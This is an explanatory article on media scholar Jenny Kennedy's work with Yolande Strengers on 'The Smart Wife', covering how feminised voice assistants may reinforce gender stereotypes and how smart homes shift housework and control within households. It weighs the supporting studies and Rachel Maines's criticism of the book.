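# Jenny Kennedy's public commentary on gender, AI assistants and smart homes

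## Who Jenny Kennedy is and where she has made her case

Jenny Kennedy is a media scholar at RMIT University in Melbourne who studies technology in the home. She wrote *The Smart Wife* (2020) with Yolande Strengers, a digital sociologist at Monash University. The book is about robots, voice assistants (software that answers spoken requests, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or Google Assistant) and smart homes, whose lights, locks, appliances or speakers people can automate or control remotely. Kennedy and Strengers argue in the book, and in related articles, interviews and talks, that technology companies have modelled many of these products on an outdated picture of the housewife. They say these designs affect how people treat women and who does the housework. They propose what they call a feminist reboot, which would redesign the devices and change who designs them.

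### Career

Kennedy worked in television and as a multimedia producer before studying household media, which led her to smart homes. She has a bachelor's degree in film and television, a master's in critical inquiry and a doctorate in media and communication, according to *Why Smart Home Devices Need a Feminist Reboot* (2021), an event page of the Digital Innovation Festival (DIF) in the state of Victoria.

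Kennedy was researching gender and domestic technology before she wrote about the smart wife. In 2015, while at the Swinburne Institute for Social Research in Melbourne, she was corresponding author of a journal article on digital housekeeping, the work of setting up, connecting, updating and repairing a household's technology. Kennedy (2015) treated this work as a form of housework that, like other domestic labour, contributes to a person's identity and self-worth, and asked what is at stake in how men and women divide it. She still discussed digital housekeeping five years later in interviews about *The Smart Wife*. She also worked with Martin Gibbs, Michael Arnold, Bjørn Nansen and Rowan Wilken on the University of Melbourne's *Digital domesticity*, a project on how families negotiate their use of media technologies. A book of the same name came out in 2020, the same year as *The Smart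 Wife*.

Kennedy was a postdoctoral research fellow at RMIT when she did most of her public speaking on smart wives. From 2020 to 2023 she held a Discovery Early Career Research Award, a competitive Australian Research Council (ARC) fellowship. She is now an associate professor in media and communication and an associate investigator at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), according to the centre's profile, *Jenny Kennedy*.

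Kennedy's work no longer seems to centre on gender and AI. In 2020 Liquid Architecture's *Jenny Kennedy*, a biography on an arts organisation's website, listed two subjects: the digital inclusion of low-income people, and the gendering of AI and automation in the home. MPavilion's *Jenny Kennedy*, from 2022, lists the same two. Her current ADM+S profile focuses only on digital inclusion, meaning whether people can afford, reach and use the internet, and names low-income families, rural women and remote Indigenous communities in particular. An early example of this work is her evaluation of Connected Students, a programme of the telephone company Telstra that ran from 2020 to 2022. According to the Australian Digital Inclusion Index's *Connected Students project*, Telstra gave low-income households around Shepparton, in Victoria, a laptop, a router and two years of unlimited broadband. The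 supervision projects on RMIT University's staff page, *Dr. Jenny Kennedy*, include one on digital inclusion from March 2026 and none on voice assistants.

### Wifework and the smart wife

Wifework is the housework, care, scheduling and emotional support that people have traditionally expected of wives. The word is central to *Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy on The Smart Wife*, the Institute for Gender and the Economy's summary of an online talk the two gave for the Rotman School of Management in Toronto. Strengers and Kennedy count not only vacuuming and laundry as wifework, but also remembering the dry cleaning and telling the children a bedtime story. Their book, *The Smart Wife*, also includes sex among a wife's traditional duties.

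Strengers and Kennedy begin their explanation of why anyone would build a machine for this with what they call the slow death of the wife. As more women took paid jobs, fewer were available to do the unpaid work at home. The Australian journalist Annabel Crabb calls the resulting shortage "the wife drought". Strengers and Kennedy say the technology industry made products to fill the gap, and deliberately gave many of them feminine traits so that people would feel comfortable having them in the house.

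A smart wife is a device or piece of software that does wifework. Kennedy's own definition, in Digital Trends' *It's time to give Siri, Alexa, and other smart home devices a feminist reboot*, is very broad and covers any technology "designed to perform any kind of wifely role in the home". By this definition, a robot vacuum with no voice or name is as much a smart wife as Alexa is. Strengers defined the term more narrowly in *Smart wife in crisis*, an article on the pandemic that she wrote alone, as "feminised technologies that take on the duties and traits of stereotypical housewives". Feminised means given a voice, name, body or manner that people associate with women, so under this definition a device must both do the chores and resemble a woman in some way.

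The two versions cover different products, and different evidence is relevant to each. We may learn something about Alexa from an experiment on how people speak to a female voice, but very little about a washing machine. Who untangles the robot vacuum is a fair question about the division of housework, whether or not the vacuum has a female voice.

*Male-Order Brides* covers a wide range of products. Strengers and Kennedy start with the assistants Alexa, Siri and Google Home, which at the time had female voices by default in most markets, then turn to appliances and domestic robots. According to *Help or hindrance?* (2020), an article on Strengers' views, the Roomba robot vacuum was inspired by Rosie, the robot maid in the 1960s cartoon *The Jetsons*, and many owners name theirs after her. Strengers and Kennedy also include social and care robots such as Pepper, and point out that women stand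 to benefit most from these because they live longer than men and are more likely to develop dementia.

Some products are designed to act as wives. The Japanese company Vinclu makes Gatebox, a glass tube about 30 centimetres high that holds a hologram of a young woman named Azuma Hikari, whom her creators describe as a "bride character". The software greets its owner as "master", sends him messages during the day asking him to come home early, adjusts the heating and remembers the couple's anniversary. Harmony, a sex robot from the American company RealDoll, has 18 selectable personality traits, including jealousy, shyness and insecurity, and remembers its user's favourite food.

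Few people own the products in these examples, and Strengers herself calls sex robots a niche market. Smart speakers were already a mass product by 2020, when Strengers and Kennedy put ownership in the United States at more than 66 million people, over a quarter of adults. Most of their claims about effects on society at large therefore have to rest on the speakers and ordinary appliances.

### Articles, interviews and talks

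Most of Kennedy's public commentary on smart homes dates from 2018 to 2022, and much of it appeared around the book's release. Nearly all of it predates the wide use of chatbots built on large language models, which began at the end of 2022.

On September 26, 2018, The Conversation, a site where academics write for a general readership, published *One reason people install smart home tech is to show off to their friends*, by Kennedy, Larissa Nicholls, Paula Arcari and Strengers. The article describes what early adopters in 31 households liked and disliked about their smart homes. It accompanied *The 3Ps* (2018), a research report by Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues whose title stands for protection, productivity and pleasure. The article contains some of the later argument, including the observation that men usually bring the technology into the home and run it, but it doesn't use the term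 "smart wife". The research also had a partner in the industry it examined. A 2020 reprint of the article includes an acknowledgement of contributions from Melissa Gregg, a research director at the chipmaker Intel.

Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), including Gregg, presented the research in *Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home* at CHI, an academic conference on human-computer interaction, in Glasgow in May 2019. Monash University's press statement, *Future tech lacks female smarts*, mostly quotes Strengers, who led the study. It quotes Kennedy on a participant the team called Angela, a chief executive and single mother who had switched her assistants to male voices because she didn't want to teach her two sons that cleaning and administration are women's jobs. The trade press repeated the quotation in articles such as CIO's *Women uneasy about smart home technology*.

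MIT Press released *The Smart Wife* in September 2020, and several outlets ran extracts that year. Slate's, *Male-Order Brides*, is the fullest short statement of the case. It covers the range of products, the scarcity of women in computing, and the effect on how people treat women. BBC Science Focus ran an extract on the environment, *Voice assistants*, in which Kennedy and Strengers compare Alexa to the Borg, the *Star Trek* species that absorbs others into a collective mind. They argue that the soothing voice hides the mining, factory labour and waste behind the device. The New Daily, an Australian news site, also ran an extract.

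Kennedy also gave interviews about the work. Jenny McGrath's interview for Digital Trends quotes both Kennedy and Strengers at some length. On September 16, 2020, Kennedy appeared without Strengers on *Byte Into It*, a technology programme on the Melbourne community radio station Triple R, in the episode *Smart Design for a Utopian Future* (2020). Liquid Architecture lists her in its programme for *Machine Listening, a curriculum*, on October 2. The teaching material from that event includes an exercise on the Sandpoints site, *Choose your own smart wife*, in which participants pick a voice for a home assistant and write its introduction.

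Besides giving the Toronto talk together, Kennedy and Strengers joined Crabb on a panel for the Monash University podcast *Who needs a wife?* when Kennedy was still a postdoctoral fellow. They were also interviewed for Talks at Google, a series hosted by the company whose Google Home is one of the products the book criticises. Jan Schneider moderated the interview, which went online on July 27, 2021, and Nickels (2021) reported it for ADM+S a week later in *Why smart home devices need a feminist reboot*. In 2022 Kennedy was a collaborator at MPavilion, a public design programme in Melbourne, and her biography for it still listed the gendering of AI among her current projects.

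### Which words are Kennedy's

Kennedy did much of this work with Strengers, so it is easy to credit one with something the other said. The book and its extracts present the views of both. Slate and BBC Science Focus each adapted or edited the text, so the book is the better source for exact wording. Strengers is named first on the cover and in Slate, but Kennedy is named first in BBC Science Focus, so the order of names does not show who wrote what.

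Interviews are more useful for telling Kennedy's views from Strengers's. In Digital Trends, Kennedy defines a smart wife, talks about the division of housework and the burden of digital housekeeping, and explains why swearing at a feminised device worries her. She also asks who gets to write the code. Strengers talks about the type of woman the devices portray, the influence of science fiction and the wish to make robots likable. This split between them fits Kennedy's earlier research on household labour, but it reflects one journalist's choice of quotations, and nothing in the interview suggests that they disagree.

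In its summary of a talk, the Institute for Gender and the Economy attributes to Kennedy the remark that a smart wife brings an assumption "that you should be more organized". It names no speaker for the next sentences, on how the added pressure backfires for women and how the devices themselves need looking after, so these are best read as the institute's paraphrase of a shared position.

The hardest article to attribute exists in two versions. Monash Lens, the university's magazine, published *Help or hindrance?* on November 11, 2020. It is written in the third person, and Strengers is the only author interviewed. Five days later, BroadAgenda's *Alexa and Siri?* (2020), from the University of Canberra, recast the piece in Strengers' first person, so that "Dr Strengers and Dr Kennedy" became "Dr Kennedy and I". The claim that men are "clearly in the lead" in creating smart wives appears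 as both women's view in the Slate extract, as a quotation from the book in Monash Lens, and as Strengers' own narration in BroadAgenda. It comes from the book, so it belongs to both women. But the story of householders apologising for a "glitchy" female assistant comes from Strengers' own fieldwork and should not be credited to Kennedy.

Other people have written on the same theme, sometimes in the same outlets. The Conversation's *Smart homes promise to end the wife drought but where do women fit in* makes several of the same points as Kennedy, but it does not name her and credits Nicholls as co-author of the conference presentation on the topic. Ramona Vijeyarasa, a law professor at the University of Technology Sydney, published a more recent Conversation article on feminine AI assistants and abuse on January 27, 2026. The broadcaster Allan Boyd interviewed her in *Ramona Vijeyarasa*.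 ADM+S reports that Superbots, a 2024 school programme about voice software, drew on Strengers' research, and does not credit Kennedy with a part in it.

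## How feminised assistants are said to reinforce stereotypes about women

Strengers and Kennedy argue in several steps that female-voiced assistants affect how people treat women. They say that mostly male teams design the products, drawing on the 1950s housewife and on robots from film and television. The resulting assistants are agreeable, always available and often wrong. Users scold them or call them stupid, and this habit influences users' attitudes towards women. Each of these claims could be true without the next, so each needs its own evidence.

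Suppose a man asks Alexa to add milk to the shopping list, and it plays a song instead. He swears at it and calls it stupid. Strengers and Kennedy argue that a mostly male industry has given this product a woman's voice and the chores associated with a wife. The voice leads him to treat a software fault as a scatterbrained woman's mistake. Alexa does not object, so nothing discourages him from doing it again. Over time, he gets used to abusing a female voice that helps with the housework, and such abuse comes to seem more normal. However, he may also swear at devices without a female voice, such as his printer, and he may never speak to a woman this way.

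### Who designs the assistants

Strengers and Kennedy cite figures on the computing workforce to support their claim that men lead in creating smart wives. The Slate extract gives a year for only two of them.

| Group | Figure | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers in the United States | Over 75% men | 2017 |
| Computer science degrees in the United States | 18% women, down from 37% in the early 1980s | 2016 |
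| Technical jobs at Apple, Facebook, Microsoft, Google and General Electric | 77–83% men | Not given |
| Technical jobs at Amazon | Just over 63% men | Not given |
| AI research staff at Facebook | 85% men | Not given |
| AI research staff at Google | 90% men | Not given |
| AI professors | Over 80% men | Not given |
| Leading AI researchers | 12% women | Not given |

The extract came out in 2020, so these figures date from that year or earlier. They are a better guide to the industry that produced Siri and Alexa than to the industry of 2026.

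The figures also cover only who held the jobs, not who chose the voices or why. Strengers and Kennedy infer that the imbalance "filters down" into how people imagine and build technology. They cite Safiya Umoja Noble's writing on racism and sexism in search engines such as Google's as a parallel. The inference is plausible, but Amazon doesn't fit it well. Amazon had the lowest share of men of the six companies, yet it made Alexa, which Kennedy and Strengers call the world's most popular smart wife and which had 60 per cent of the American market for voice-enabled speakers in 2019. This doesn't refute the inference, since a technical staff that is 63 per cent male is still mostly male, but company-wide totals are weak evidence about a particular design decision.

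Strengers and Kennedy use Siri as their main example of a small group of designers with a very large reach. They rely on *I'd Blush If I Could*, a 2019 report on closing gender divides in digital skills by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The title was Siri's reply to a sexist insult. UNESCO described the Siri of 2011 as "a sassy young woman" who deflected insults, flirted and served users with "playful obedience". Strengers and Kennedy add that Siri reached nearly 150 million iPhones in its first year, and argue that this allowed one company, with little input from women, to shape what the whole world expected of an AI assistant.

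UNESCO's criticism is good evidence of the character Apple wrote for Siri, but much weaker evidence of what users learned from Siri. The iPhone figure is a number of handsets, and many owners may rarely have spoken to Siri.

### The housewife and the robot maid

In *The Smart Wife*, Strengers and Kennedy name the 1950s American housewife, and her British counterpart, as the main prototype for these products. In their view, Rosie of *The Jetsons* has the values of that dutiful housewife, "with a few added bonuses". Strengers told Digital Trends that there is a clear link between the artificial women of popular culture and the design of real devices. The book traces such characters back at least to the 1949 film *The Perfect Woman*.

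The evidence that these products are modelled on a housewife varies by product. It is good for the Roomba, given Rosie's part in its history. Alexa and Facebook's Moneypenny, now retired, draw on figures who take orders but are not housewives. Kennedy and Strengers themselves say that Alexa was inspired by the computer of the Starship Enterprise in *Star Trek*, which answers a crew's questions at work. Moneypenny was named after the secretary in the James Bond stories, and the name of Microsoft's Cortana comes from gaming.

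This weakens the claim about where the designs came from more than the rest of the argument. Alexa keeps the shopping list and answers pleasantly at any hour. If users learn something about women from that combination, they would learn it even if *The Jetsons* had no influence on Amazon's designers.

Strengers and Kennedy also point to a plot that recurs in films with feminised AI, such as *The Stepford Wives* and *Ex Machina*. The artificial woman is perfect while she has little power but turns on her makers once she gains some. They find it ironic that the men who fall for her are often lonely techies. They add that, despite these problems, people often name such characters as the inspiration for real devices.

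### Preferences for female voices

Companies may choose female voices simply because customers like them, regardless of who is on the design team. Strengers and Kennedy accept that this demand exists. They write that most people prefer a female voice in a satellite navigation system because they find it warmer and more pleasant, although drivers also distrust its directions and feel badgered by its help. At home, people prefer a female assistant for talking about love and relationships and for help with housework. Some of these customers are women, since in a few reports women are more interested than men in voice assistants.

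Strengers and Kennedy use this research to explain why the products sell and to warn that a company that gives people the voice they expect for a chore may strengthen that expectation.

A recent experiment supports part of this. Videira and DeAndrea (2026), in *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine*, asked participants to evaluate AI assistants that appeared female or male and did a stereotypically feminine or masculine task. The researchers measured credibility, defined as competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. Participants did not prefer female assistants overall. Assistants they perceived as very feminine had the highest credibility of all on feminine tasks and the lowest on masculine ones. The credibility of masculine assistants did not depend on the task.

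The experiment did not find a general preference for female assistants, but it did support the narrower point about matching gender to the task. A very feminine Alexa should seem credible when it handles the shopping list, but less so when it gives advice on, say, car repair. A masculine assistant could do both without losing credibility. The experiment tests whether people apply existing stereotypes to assistants, not whether using assistants strengthens those stereotypes. The most striking result also depends on how feminine the assistant seemed to each participant, which is harder to control than the design.

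User preferences may also affect how an assistant responds to its own mistakes. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), by Hao Cui and Taha Yasseri, cites research in which male users preferred apologetic feminine voice assistants to apologetic masculine ones. A company that tested its error messages on men would therefore have a commercial reason to use an apologetic feminine voice.

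### How people treat feminised AI

People often talk about a software fault as if it were a flaw in the assistant's character. Digital Trends recalls that when users found Siri would swear if asked for a second definition of "mother", reporters wrote that it had "a bad mouth". Strengers and Kennedy say that owners and technology commentators describe glitchy feminised devices as ditzy. They argue that this reinforces an old and unfounded stereotype about women's intelligence.

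Verbal abuse of machines seems to be common. According to InsideHook's *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?*, Vijeyarasa's Conversation essay cites a 2025 study in which "up to 50%" of exchanges between people and machines were verbally abusive. That figure is an upper limit rather than an average, and we can't tell from it alone whether a female voice attracts more abuse than a male one. Finding out would require experiments in which only the gender changes.

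One example is a pay study by researchers from the University of Limerick, SKEMA Business School and the University of Zurich (International Business Times UK, *AI Gender Pay Gap Exposed as Female-Looking Agent Is Paid 10.25% Less*, 2026). They had 189 people do office tasks in virtual reality with AI assistants that all ran on the same language model. The assistants were a text chatbot, a faceless desk robot, and two human-like figures, Johan and Johanna. Participants received real money to divide between themselves and the assistant (Landymore, *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*, 2026).

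Participants paid Johanna 10.25 per cent less than Johan for the same work. The paper appeared in *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*, and Tilo (2026) quotes its main results in *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds*. Both women and men paid Johanna less. They also rated Johanna as less human-like, but the trust and credit they gave the two did not differ significantly. In interviews, participants said they had no preference for an AI with male or female attributes.

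This is direct evidence that people can treat a feminised system worse than an identical masculine one, even when they say they don't care about its gender. However, underpaying software is very different from swearing at it, and the study concerned an office rather than a home. Participants paid Johanna less than Johan, but they paid both human-like assistants significantly more than the faceless desk robot, so the study does not suggest that making a device feminine gets it worse treatment than leaving it a plain machine.

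An earlier experiment with the same two characters suggests the same. *Humanlike AI in the workplace* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2025) describes how Anand van Zelderen, Jochen Menges and colleagues watched white-collar workers in Switzerland use the assistants in a virtual office. The workers greeted Johan or Johanna, turned to face them and often said "please" and "thank you", but gave the desk robot blunt commands. When a human-like assistant failed to understand an instruction, they tended to be tolerant and forgiving, the opposite of how the man treats Alexa. However, they were taking part in a study and facing a life-sized figure, while Alexa is a voice from a small cylinder in a private home.

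Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) tested whether people take advantage of a feminised partner. Their 402 participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do fairly well if both cooperate, but each gains most by defecting while the other cooperates. The researchers labelled each partner as a human or an AI, and as male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral. Participants exploited female-labelled AI more than they exploited humans with the same label, and distrusted male-labelled AI more than male-labelled humans. The biases resembled those people show towards each other, which suggests that participants brought them to the game.

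The two studies are harder to reconcile on how human female machines seem. Participants in the Limerick study found Johanna less human-like than Johan, but Bazazi and colleagues note in *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* that people have generally perceived female bots as more human-like than male ones.

Research on AI managers is more relevant to what happens when Alexa gets a request wrong, because it covers how people react to disappointment. Cui and Yasseri found that participants reacted more negatively when a female AI manager denied them a reward than when a male one did the same, according to Trinity College Dublin's *April 2026 Newsletter*. In a larger experiment, reported in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), 1,157 people rated an AI manager for fairness, trust, competence and three other qualities after it had either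 selected them as best player or passed them over. When only text conveyed the manager's gender, gender made no significant difference to any rating. Whether participants had been selected affected the ratings most.

An AI's gender affects how people treat it in some settings but not in others. People also get annoyed when a machine fails, whatever its gender, so an outburst at Alexa is not on its own evidence of sexism.

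### From devices to women

Kennedy's own claim about abuse is cautious. She told Digital Trends that the concern is less about a robot's feelings than about how abusing a human-like and especially a feminised object "can help normalize abuse of feminization", by which she seems to mean abuse of whatever people see as feminine. With "can help", she treats the device as one possible influence among many. In the same interview, in a passage about sex robots, she said the argument is not necessarily that users will "go out and do that to women", and added that "it just feeds the culture, and that's what we're concerned about".

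In the Slate extract, Kennedy and Strengers write that depictions of smart wives affect how we treat devices, and that this is then "reflected back in how we treat people in general", and women in particular. They present this as something that happens, whereas Kennedy's own remark is only about what could contribute. If their stronger claim is right, we should expect a man who swears at Alexa to treat women worse than he otherwise would. Kennedy's claim could hold even if his own behaviour never changed, as long as he and others became a little more tolerant of abuse. Her claim is easier to believe but harder to test, because a small shift in a whole culture is difficult to trace to voice assistants.

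The research that Strengers and Kennedy cite in the extract mostly concerns how people relate to machines, and none of it shows that a person who is rude to a female-voiced device becomes ruder to women. The first chatbot, ELIZA, imitated a psychotherapist in 1966, and its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was dismayed at how intimately his colleagues related to it. Clifford Nass and Corina Yen argued that an interactive system's success depends partly on whether we like it and how well it treats us. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, does describe an effect on human relationships, which is that we communicate less with other people and feel lonelier.

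The experiments on pay, credibility and cooperation don't show that feminised assistants reinforce stereotypes about women either. They measure how people's ideas about gender affect their treatment of AI, whereas the last step in the argument is that using AI affects those ideas. There is some evidence that a virtual experience can change associations about gender. In a virtual reality study of 253 people, researchers at NYU Abu Dhabi led by the psychologist Andrea Vial found that embodying a famous woman scientist can reduce the tendency to associate science with men. But taking on a woman's body is very different from giving orders to a female voice, and the experience weakened a stereotype rather than reinforcing one.

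In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign households a female, male or genderless assistant to use for some months, then compare how people in each group spoke to and thought about women.

### Maines's objections

The historian of technology Rachel Maines reviewed *The Smart Wife* and found this part exaggerated. She quotes the sentence about treatment being reflected back onto women, and writes that the book contains much speculation about what might happen and very little on how to measure what has happened. She doubts there is enough reliable baseline data to say that feminised devices are harming human relationships. She considers the book's warnings about privacy, stalking and hacking much better supported.

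Maines also argues that people have long sworn at machines and been rude to subordinates, including those of their own sex. Her late father-in-law, a millwright, was certain that machinery worked better when he cursed it. She could find no comparison in the book with the industrial robots that have built cars for decades. She asks whether swearing at such a robot puts human car workers at risk of abuse, and whether a feminised voice would change our relationship with it.

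The best reply to the point about industrial robots is that Kennedy's stated concern is with objects that seem human, especially feminised ones, so a robot arm with no voice, name or face falls largely outside it. The Slate extract has an example close to the talking industrial robot that Maines imagines. American fighter pilots nicknamed a female-voiced cockpit system "Bitchin' Betty" because it grew louder and sterner when they ignored it. The system did no housework, but the pilots still used an insult meant for women. The millwright cursed his machines too, but Kennedy is concerned with the kind of abuse that a female voice invites.

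Maines is right about rudeness within the same sex, and the women in the Limerick study did underpay Johanna. But they paid Johanna less than Johan, so the apparent sex of the subordinate still mattered. Maines's objection about evidence is harder to answer. It applies most strongly to the sentence she quotes, and less to Kennedy's statement that abuse "can help normalize" more of it. Yet Kennedy supports even that statement with a worry about culture, and doesn't measure how people behaved before and after they began living with Alexa.

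## How smart homes change who does the housework and who has control

Kennedy's second argument is that smart home devices create digital housekeeping, even though companies sell them as a way to save labour. While one partner is busy with this work, Kennedy argues, the other may have to take on more of the ordinary chores.

### The work around a robot vacuum

Someone has to clear the floor before a robot vacuum starts, free it when it gets tangled, and reconnect it when it loses the Wi-Fi. Kennedy told Digital Trends that digital housekeeping takes up "quite a lot of time and energy", but that people don't count it as housework. The interviewer summarises the rest of her argument. This work often falls to men, who may see gadgets as a hobby or work with technology in their jobs. While a man untangles the vacuum, his partner may end up taking out the rubbish or folding the laundry.

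Some invented figures show how this could happen. Before a couple buys a robot vacuum, she vacuums for 60 minutes a week and he folds laundry for 20. Afterwards, he spends his 20 minutes looking after the robot, while she spends 35 minutes clearing the floor for it and 20 folding the laundry. Her total falls by five minutes, to 55. If he looked after the robot and still folded the laundry, she would save 25 minutes. The time she saves depends on how long the floor takes to clear and whether he drops a chore to make time for the robot.

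In the same interview, Kennedy said that "the more devices that come into the home, the more work is created". She said this is often the case and that she expects it to continue with smart devices. The idea goes back to *More Work for Mother* (1983), a history of household technology by Ruth Schwartz Cowan. Cowan found that appliances such as washing machines changed how women did housework and how much of it men and children did, but did not greatly reduce the time women spent on it. This was partly because standards of cleanliness rose. A robot vacuum could have the same effect if a family that used to vacuum once a week comes to expect a clean floor every day.

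In Kennedy's example a man looks after the robot, but in some homes a woman does. *The Future of Housework* (Shi and Oda, 2025) describes Yumiko Oda's interviews with 30 married women in Japan about their robot vacuums. Some of the women tidied the floor and taped down the carpets before running the machine. In some families the husband and children helped at first, but often lost interest and left the wife to run it. The division of chores mostly stayed the same. The writer of an essay in Sixth Tone (2024), an English-language news site in China, recalls ordering groceries and checking on the robot vacuum while her husband played online chess. In homes like these, the device adds to the wife's work directly, without her husband dropping any chores.

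### Kennedy's household studies

For the 2015 article *Digital housekeepers and domestic expertise in the networked home*, Kennedy, Nansen and colleagues visited 22 households in Victoria in 2013 and 2014, all with high-speed broadband. They interviewed the residents and asked for a tour of their technology. They counted people as experts if they understood the systems, could explain them to others and used them almost automatically. Based on what household members said about themselves and each other, 17 of the 29 men and teenage boys were experts, compared with 6 of the 28 women and teenage girls.

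Many of the women used technology competently but left decisions about it to a man. Jeremy, a university lecturer in network design, spent a night a week maintaining his home system. He sometimes announced that there would be no internet or television recordings for an hour, and admitted that he didn't pick a convenient time. Kennedy and colleagues describe a cycle in which the person most interested does the work and becomes more expert, so the others leave more of it to him. He then builds a more complicated system that only he can run. There were exceptions, such as Christine, who set up the media system in a house she shared with two others.

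Kennedy and colleagues write much less about other chores. They say only that it is "possible to speculate" that whoever does the digital housekeeping does it instead of other chores, which the rest of the household then has to do. They did not measure how long anyone spent on housework. The equipment they describe is mostly computers, televisions and hard drives, not voice assistants.

The 2019 study of early adopters is closer to the argument of *The Smart Wife*. Strengers and colleagues interviewed 25 men and 17 women in 31 Australian households. Each visit lasted between one and two and a half hours and included a tour of the technology, which the researchers photographed. They grouped the results under protection, productivity and pleasure, Intel's three aims for the smart home:

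- Protection came from devices such as cameras and locks, and people usually spoke of it as care. David, for example, watched his children on camera without their knowledge, to check that they were doing their homework.
- Productivity mostly meant small conveniences, such as controlling the lights by voice, and saving energy.
- Pleasure came from coloured lighting and music, and for many of the men from tinkering with the devices.

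Men did most of the digital housekeeping in these homes too. Gabriel spent up to 12 hours a week on it and called it his hobby. The study's closest match to Kennedy's argument is Johnno, whose work on the system took time away from other household chores. But the researchers say only that digital housekeeping is "potentially" taking men away from chores, and they call for more research on how it changes the division of housework.

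Angela, the chief executive who gave her assistants male voices, was an exception because she looked after her own technology. She used Google Home for her calendar, shopping lists and timers, and her smart lock sent access codes to people who rented her house in summer. She liked the time this saved, but she thought that earlier household appliances had "just crammed more into our lives" and expected home automation to do the same. Her worry is close to Cowan's. As a single mother, she had no partner to leave her with extra chores, but more paid work and housework could still fill the time she saved.

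Small interview studies are useful for showing how a household comes to depend on one person and for revealing work that surveys of housework leave out. They can't establish how common this is, or whether women in smart homes do more housework on average than they otherwise would. Most of the households in the 2019 study had an adult, usually a man, who worked in technology or a related field. Most of those that disclosed their income were well off, and nearly all the couples were heterosexual. The researchers say the findings cannot be generalised.

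Studying enthusiasts may also exaggerate the difference between men and women. *Energy personas in Danish households* (2025) cites research in which men were often the competent users in "frontrunner" homes, while skills could be more evenly shared elsewhere. But the difference also appears outside these studies. *Who really benefits from smart tech at home* (Mckie, 2025) cites a survey by the security company Kaspersky, which found that 72 per cent of men set up their family's smart devices, compared with 47 per cent of women.

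### Do other chores shift?

Aagaard interviewed 14 men and 12 women in 15 Danish smart homes for *When Smart Technologies Enter Household Practices* (2022). Men again did most of the digital housekeeping. Many said they spent more time on it than before, and Aagaard suggests they may have done less of the other housework as a result. But when asked directly, most participants said the division of tasks had not changed. One man, Erik, said the roles had "just become more affirmed", because he had always handled the technology and there was now more of it.

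In Adam's home, by contrast, the technology moved chores from a woman to a man. He and his partner Cecilie had bought a robot vacuum, a robot lawnmower and sensors that sent a message when the plants needed water. Adam had hardly ever watered the plants before, but now he did it whenever a message arrived, and Cecilie watered them only if he told her they needed it. He also enjoyed running the vacuum and the mower.

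Aagaard also found that digital housekeeping can include the planning that women more often do, such as noticing what someone needs and working out how to provide it. John's hobby was also a way of caring for his wife Connie, who has weak joints and a poor memory. He programmed a small cube that locks the front door, turns off the kitchen lights and draws the blind when she shakes it at night. As with the Australian studies, the sample is too small to show how much time men and women spend on each kind of work. Nine of the households also came from Facebook groups for smart home enthusiasts, where only men answered the request for participants.

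Couples may disagree about whether digital housekeeping is housework. Helene Teigen's Norwegian research, described in OsloMet's *The rise of digital housekeeping*, found that men tended to see it as a contribution to the household, while women saw it more as the man's hobby. Kennedy wants people to count it as housework, but that would also raise men's recorded share. Whether it should count probably depends on the task. Restoring the family's Wi-Fi is housework, but Jeremy also ran half a dozen websites from home that only he visited, which is hard to count as a chore.

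The most useful figures come from Komatsu (2026), *The Effects of Time-Saving Technology Use on Household Time Allocation*, which used a Japanese survey that followed the same people from 2019 to 2022. Comparing each person with themselves in other years removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as how much they care about a clean house. The table gives the change in weekly housework associated with using a robot vacuum. The ranges come from models that adjusted for different sets of circumstances, such as work and income.

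| Group | Change in housework per week |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9 to 2.8 hours less |
| Married women | 3.1 to 4.7 hours less |
| Married men | 0.5 to 1.0 hours less, with at most weak statistical support |

These results count against the idea that a robot vacuum usually makes as much work for women as it saves. Married women who used one did several hours less housework, far more than the five minutes in the invented example. However, the survey measured only the combined time for cooking, laundry, shopping and cleaning, so it doesn't show how much work went into tidying up for the robot or maintaining it. Other changes could also explain part of the result. For example, a woman who takes a job may buy a robot vacuum and cut back on housework in the same year.

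An experiment can deal with that last problem. Komatsu describes a trial in which Mizobuchi and Yamagami distributed robot vacuums at random among 300 Japanese households. The vacuums reduced cleaning time, and people used the time saved for activities such as eating and resting. Komatsu does not give separate results for wives and husbands.

Even if women save time, men may not be doing a larger share of the remaining work. Strengers told Monash Lens that she and Kennedy were concerned these devices might halt some of the progress towards sharing housework and care. Mckie describes a father called Hugo, from interviews with 12 families, who noticed that his wife was stressed while cooking and put a smart clock in the kitchen to help her manage several timers. Mckie suggests that he could have cooked the meal with her. Komatsu's results partly fit this concern, since married men did not do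 more housework when their household had a robot vacuum.

Women still do more housework than men in countries where smart home devices are common. In the United States, women average 2 hours and 19 minutes a day and men 1 hour and 34 minutes, according to a Pew Research Center analysis reported in The Persistent's *Women Are (Still) Spending More Time Doing Housework*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that men also had more leisure in 2025, at 5.8 hours a day compared with 5.0 for women. These averages include homes with and without smart devices, so they don't show whether the devices affect the gap.

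### Control and domestic abuse

Whoever sets up a smart home often controls the accounts that run it. In Aagaard's study, John was the sole owner of the household's Google account and had programmed the assistant to call him "Lord and Master". The name was a joke, but Connie could not configure the devices herself. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the United Kingdom, one participant's father was the only person in the family who could manage, delete or share recordings. Hugo had disabled the ordinary light switches in favour of voice commands, and his children struggled to turn the lights on and off. One of Teigen's participants sat in the dark until her husband came home because she could not get the assistant to turn on the light.

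These men may have meant no harm, but an abusive partner could use the same kind of control deliberately. Strengers and colleagues warn that he could follow a woman's movements on cameras or use a smart lock to restrict her access to the house. Some participants, including Floyd, a man with advanced IT skills, raised these possibilities. The researchers found no cases of abuse in the households they visited. They describe the risk as a "logical extension" of a home in which one user, usually a man, has increasing control.

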